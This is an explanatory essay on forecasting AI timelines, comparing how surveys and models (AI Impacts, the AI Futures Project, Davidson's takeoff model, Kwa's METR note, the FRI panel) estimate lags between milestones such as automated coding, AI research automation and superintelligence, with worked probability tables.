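| 2040 | 2042 (9%) | 2050 (12%) | 2070 (9%) |
| 2060 | 2062 (12%) | 2070 (16%) | 2090 (12%) |

By 2050, the probability is 60% for AI research and 42% for every task (9 + 12 + 9 + 12).

The later milestone might also never follow the earlier one. If she gave that a 10% chance, her curve for every task would level off at 90%. The gamma curves in the survey analysis can't level off there because they always rise towards 100%.

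### Lags that depend on the starting date

The table assumes that the lag is the same whenever it starts, which is often implausible. If machines can do AI research as early as 2030, AI has probably turned out to be easier than expected, and the remaining tasks may be easier too.

To represent this, the forecaster could change the probabilities of the three lags to 60%, 30% and 10% after a start in 2030, and to 7.5%, 47.5% and 45% after a start in 2060. The 2040 row stays the same. Averaged over all the starting dates, the lags still have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Someone who thinks a late start means a short lag could instead swap the figures for 2 and 30 years in the 2030 and 2060 rows.

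| Every task by | Same lag for every start | Early start, short lag | Late start, short lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 9% | 18% | 3% |
| 2050 | 42% | 48% | 33% |
| 2060 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 2070 | 88% | 82% | 97% |

The three forecasts match on AI research, the overall spread of lags and the median year for every task, but their probabilities that machines can do everything by 2032 differ by a factor of six. Asking forecasters only for a typical lag would not reveal this difference.

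### Why the gap between two median years is not the median lag

In the original example, the median year is 2040 for AI research and 2060 for every task, a gap of 20 years. The median lag between the two milestones is only 10 years. Adding that lag to 2040 gives 2050, when the probability that AI can do every task is still 42%.

This is because an early start doesn't make up for a long lag, or the reverse. If machines can do AI research in 2030 but take another 30 years to be able to do every task, they miss 2050. They also miss it if they can do AI research only in 2060, even with a lag of 2 years. Machines can do every task by 2050 only if they can do AI research by 2040 and the lag is at most 10 years, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Means do add up (2045 plus 13.6 years is 2058.6), but a forecaster who gives "never" any probability has no mean date.

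Real forecasts show the same effect. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, the forecaster Eli Lifland gave median dates of about 2032 for fully automated coding and 2035 for AI that is better than top experts at practically all cognitive tasks. Those dates are about three years apart, but his median estimate of the lag between the two milestones was about 1.25 years. He explained that both of his distributions have long tails of late dates. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal similarly points out that for lognormal distributions, a common choice for uncertain waiting times, the median of a sum is larger than the sum of the medians.

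The 56-year gap between HLMI and FAOL in the 2024 survey is therefore not a typical researcher's estimate of the lag, and the two milestones are also in the wrong order.

### From an automated coder to superintelligence

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group mentions the survey's dates of 2047 and 2116 as part of its case for making its own forecast instead of trusting experts. Its model has these main milestones:

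| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can do all AI research and development, and chooses experiments as well as the best human researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

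The superhuman AI researcher is close to AI Impacts' AI-researcher milestone, and top-expert-dominating AI is roughly HLMI restricted to mental tasks. The model therefore puts these two milestones in the opposite order from the survey's respondents. It has no equivalent of FAOL because it leaves out physical work.

For *AI 2027*, the group estimated each lag separately. It guessed how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from the new AI, then divided that time by how much the AI would speed them up. In Lifland's rough example, a step that would take people three years takes three fifths of a year when AI makes the work five times as fast. He considers the human-only times the weakest part of the estimate, because it is hard to know how to even ask about them.

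The newer model replaces these separate guesses with one simulation of AI research and calculates the lags from it. Much depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better AI has better taste and gets more research out of the same chips, but each further improvement also needs more research than the one before. If making AI software ten times as efficient multiplies the research done per year by 10^M, and the next tenfold gain needs 10^β times as much accumulated research, then each gain takes about 10^(β − M) times as long as the last. With M = 2 and β = 1.5, each gain takes about a third as long, and progress accelerates even without new chips. With M = 1.5 and β = 2, each gain takes about three times as long.

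With Lifland's median settings, research taste alone isn't enough for acceleration, and each doubling of AI's effect on research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of his simulations, though, the doublings get faster. The simulations gave a 26% chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and the wider economy.

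The simulations tend to combine an early start with a short lag. Of all the simulations, 17% had feedback at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* model, compared with 35% of those that reached superhuman coding in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, isn't sure this is right. He suspects that a late start could also mean a very short lag, because companies will have accumulated so many chips by then.

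### The 2026 updates and their critics

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought the length of coding tasks AI can do was doubling about every four months, instead of every five and a half. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. In a sequence, evidence that changes the date of the first milestone also changes the later dates, whereas in the AI Impacts survey each date moves separately.

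Critics objected to basing the first date only on METR's measurements of task length. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, points out that the model has 33 adjustable numbers. Changing the one that controls whether doublings get easier as tasks get longer can move the predicted date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

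Kwa's own model has eight parameters. As AI does a growing share f of the work in AI research, people's remaining work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. The median simulation passes 99% in late 2032. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours and doesn't put much weight on the exact year. The model covers only AI research, so it doesn't estimate the lag to later milestones. Still, his date is much earlier than the 2023 survey's date for automating AI researchers' jobs, which was after 2050.

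In a later update, the AI Futures Project accepted that task length has "huge weaknesses" as a guide and added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. Starting in mid-2026, the gain would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

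A reader's comment under the update questions this method, arguing that AI could greatly speed up programmers and still be unable to work without them, since any speed-up multiplied by zero programmers is still zero. The same problem would arise for any milestone that requires machines to work unaided.

The update also changed the lags. The group had forgotten that a company must retrain its AI before it benefits from a better algorithm, and including this makes the later milestones follow more slowly. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, also adjusted the lags by hand. He gave each simulation a maximum time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI of two, five or ten years, or no limit, with equal probability. Each simulation also had a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. He then replaced the model's forecast of the automated coder's date (X in the formula above) with his own,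 which was less confident (60% by January 2030 instead of 70%), and combined it with the adjusted lags.

All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they do not account for governments or companies slowing it down.

Forecasters at AI Futures Project still disagree about the lags between milestones. The group attributes most of their disagreement about what follows the automated coder to different guesses about how quickly research taste improves. On the group's scale, Kokotajlo's median is 3 and Lifland's is 2.3.

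### Davidson's model of automation by share of tasks

An earlier model defines its milestones so that they can't come in the wrong order. In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how many years will pass between when AI could readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks and when it could readily take over all of them. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the change within a year and that there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task.

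Davidson counts tasks, including the mental parts of manual jobs, such as a plumber making sense of what he sees. Even careful readers switch between "task" and "job". Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, for example, describes the starting point as AI that can do 20% of "all human jobs".

He estimates the lag by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) it takes to train AI for all of the tasks than for a fifth of them. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten. The speed is how quickly developers increase effective compute. He then adds complications:

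| What the estimate includes | Lag from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, at half a factor of ten per year | 8 years |
| Bottlenecks that slow the effect of investment | about 12 years |
| AI doing part of the research | about 5 years |
| Uncertainty about all the inputs (median result) | about 3 years |

In the full simulation, the lag had a 10% chance of being shorter than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of being longer than 12.5 years.

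The distance is the least certain part. Davidson considers one to eight factors of ten plausible, which would mean a lag of 2 to 16 years at the speed in the first row. His *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives arguments for both a short and a long distance. Human brains have only about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do even 20% of our tasks, so the last 80% might take little extra training. On the other hand, people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most workers farmed, using methods that brought them nowhere near automating the rest. AI could also do the first 20% of tasks using strengths, such as a huge memory, that help little with the others.

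The lag also depends on how hard it is to build AI that can do everything. Davidson gives a 25% chance of a lag under a year under his usual assumption about how much training this would take. If the requirement were 100,000 times smaller, he would put the chance at 40%. When such AI is easier to build, it arrives sooner and less progress is needed during the lag, so an early start again goes with a short lag.

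Davidson treats adoption as a separate process. He expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of the tasks to being able to do all of them in about three years. He expects employers to take around ten years to go from using it for 20% of the tasks to using it for 95%, provided that the AI does what people want. If survey respondents understood FAOL as adoption, his estimate would explain a lag of about a decade after HLMI, but not one of 56 or more years.

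Davidson's median year for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks was 2043. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. Davidson acknowledges that the model leaves out both training data as an input and delays in putting AI to use, and that it assumes AI improves smoothly. He also admits that the choice of 20% as a starting point is fairly arbitrary.

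### Asking experts for lags

Most of the lags in these models are guesses by a few people, but a survey could ask many more. The interviewer would ask when machines will be able to do AI research, then ask: "Suppose it happens in 2035. How long until they can do every job?" Repeating the second question with 2050 and 2070 would show whether the lag depends on the starting date. Each respondent would give four answers of three numbers each. That is twelve numbers, fewer than the fifteen that AI Impacts' FAOL group gave before reaching the question about FAOL.

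A world in which AI research becomes automatable by 2035 is probably one in which other things have also gone faster than expected, and the answer should reflect that. A respondent could easily misunderstand the condition and might imagine today's world with one new machine in it. Question format can also affect the lags, since "how many years until a 50% chance?" and "what is the chance within 20 years?" could produce different curves, as they did for HLMI.

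A form that accepts only positive lags can also hide a misunderstanding. A respondent who takes "task" narrowly may believe that HLMI will come before FAOL. If the form allows only the opposite order, the answers will look coherent and the analyst won't discover the misunderstanding. The form should accept zero and "never" as answers and include a box for objecting to the order.

An alternative is to ask the same person for all the dates, point out any contradictions and let them revise. This makes forecasts more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. A researcher whose answers for 2043 match the averages in the 2023 survey (34.7% for HLMI and 12.3% for FAOL) could remove the conflict by lowering the first number or raising the second.

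| Answers for 2043 | Squared error if neither arrives | Squared error if both arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.136 | 1.196 |
| Both at 12.3% | 0.030 | 1.538 |
| Both at 34.7% | 0.241 | 0.853 |
| Both at 23.5% | 0.110 | 1.170 |

Each of the first two corrections makes her forecast worse in one of the outcomes. The compromise in the last row improves it in both, but people who revise an answer usually decide that one of their numbers was wrong, so whether revision improves accuracy depends on whether they pick the right one. The studies that gave coherent forecasters more weight can't be used to tell whether revision helps, because those forecasters were consistent without being prompted.

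### Order and definitions on the 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) already asks its panel first whether AGI will arrive before 2100 and then, if so, when. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, and they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. In the same survey, FRI asked when AI will be able to do, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The experts' median was 2030. Superforecasters gave 2028 for the software tasks and 2047 for AGI.

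These milestones are in a sensible order, but their definitions don't guarantee it. FRI's AGI only has to outperform a very good programmer on 90% of the job's non-physical tasks, and the other 10% could include some long projects.

Comparing the panel with AI Impacts' respondents is harder, because neither definition is simply the stricter one.

| | HLMI (AI Impacts) | AGI (FRI) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Included | Excluded |
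| Share of tasks | All | At least 90% in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than the 90th-percentile professional |
| Cost | Cheaper than people | Up to five times the cost of people |
| Availability | Feasible | Commercially available, and most panelists agree that it exists |

AGI is easier than HLMI on most rows, so it should come earlier. But AI Impacts' respondents dated HLMI to 2042 in the 2024 round, while the panel's answers imply an even chance of AGI by about 2058. The higher professional standard and the wait for a commercial product could justify some delay, but 16 years seems a lot. More likely, the two groups disagree about the pace of AI. A footnote in FRI's announcement also defines the milestone by "top human performance" instead of the 90th percentile, which adds to the confusion.

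The AI Futures Project quotes a figure for Metaculus that also includes forecasts from Manifold, a prediction market. It gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. A single combined date can't show whether forecasters put related milestones in a logical order.

### Errors that a sequence can hide

Assuming a non-negative lag between two milestones is safe only if their definitions guarantee the order. Machines that can do every task can also do AI research, so the AI research milestone must arrive no later than the all-tasks milestone. Nothing guarantees that automated coding will come before machines that can fold laundry, and a model that puts those two in sequence would exclude a future where laundry folding comes first, which could easily happen.

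Even where the order is certain, the stages may not be separate. The AI Futures Project treats research taste as a skill that AI masters after coding. Halstead mentions preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, showed about as much research taste as human experts on problems with checkable answers. If that holds for real research, much of the expected lag after the automated coder could disappear. Kwa sees early research taste as part of the planning that goes into coding, not as a separate skill.

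Breaking a milestone into many steps can also make it look too distant or improbable. If it requires five steps and each seems 80% likely, multiplying gives 33%. But success at the early steps is usually evidence that the later ones will succeed too. If the first step is 80% likely, the second is 90% likely once the first has succeeded, and each of the last three is 95% likely once those before it have succeeded, the result is 62%.

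One version of the *AI 2027* forecast added up the time AI would need to close six gaps after reaching a certain level on coding tasks. According to titotal, the central estimates for the gaps were 3, 6, 1.4, 1.7, 6.9 and 5.5 months, or 24.5 months in total before any speed-up from AI. Adding them assumes that AI closes one gap at a time. If developers worked on all six at once, the wait could be as short as the longest gap, 6.9 months. titotal's main complaint is that nobody can check such numbers, because they describe a technology that doesn't exist yet. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters admit a few mistakes but reject most of the criticism.

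A consistent set of dates can also be wrong as a whole. If the first date is ten years too early and the lags are right, every later date is also ten years too early, and the error can't be detected from the forecast alone. The inconsistent answers to the two AI Impacts questions at least showed that something was wrong. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project's median for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because the group had corrected errors in its model. For example, the model had assumed that doubling the speed of research doubles the speed of progress indefinitely, although new ideas become harder to find.

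For the same reason, agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems. In the latest update, the methods based on task length, revenue and programmers' speed-up all gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the threshold for each method, and all three rely on the same projections of computing power. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simple version of the speed-up method before he chose his numbers for it. Lifland allows for unknown mistakes by setting his own date later than the model's. In 2025, his date for superhuman coding was 2030, while the model's was December 2028. The corrected model, with his median settings, gave December 2031.
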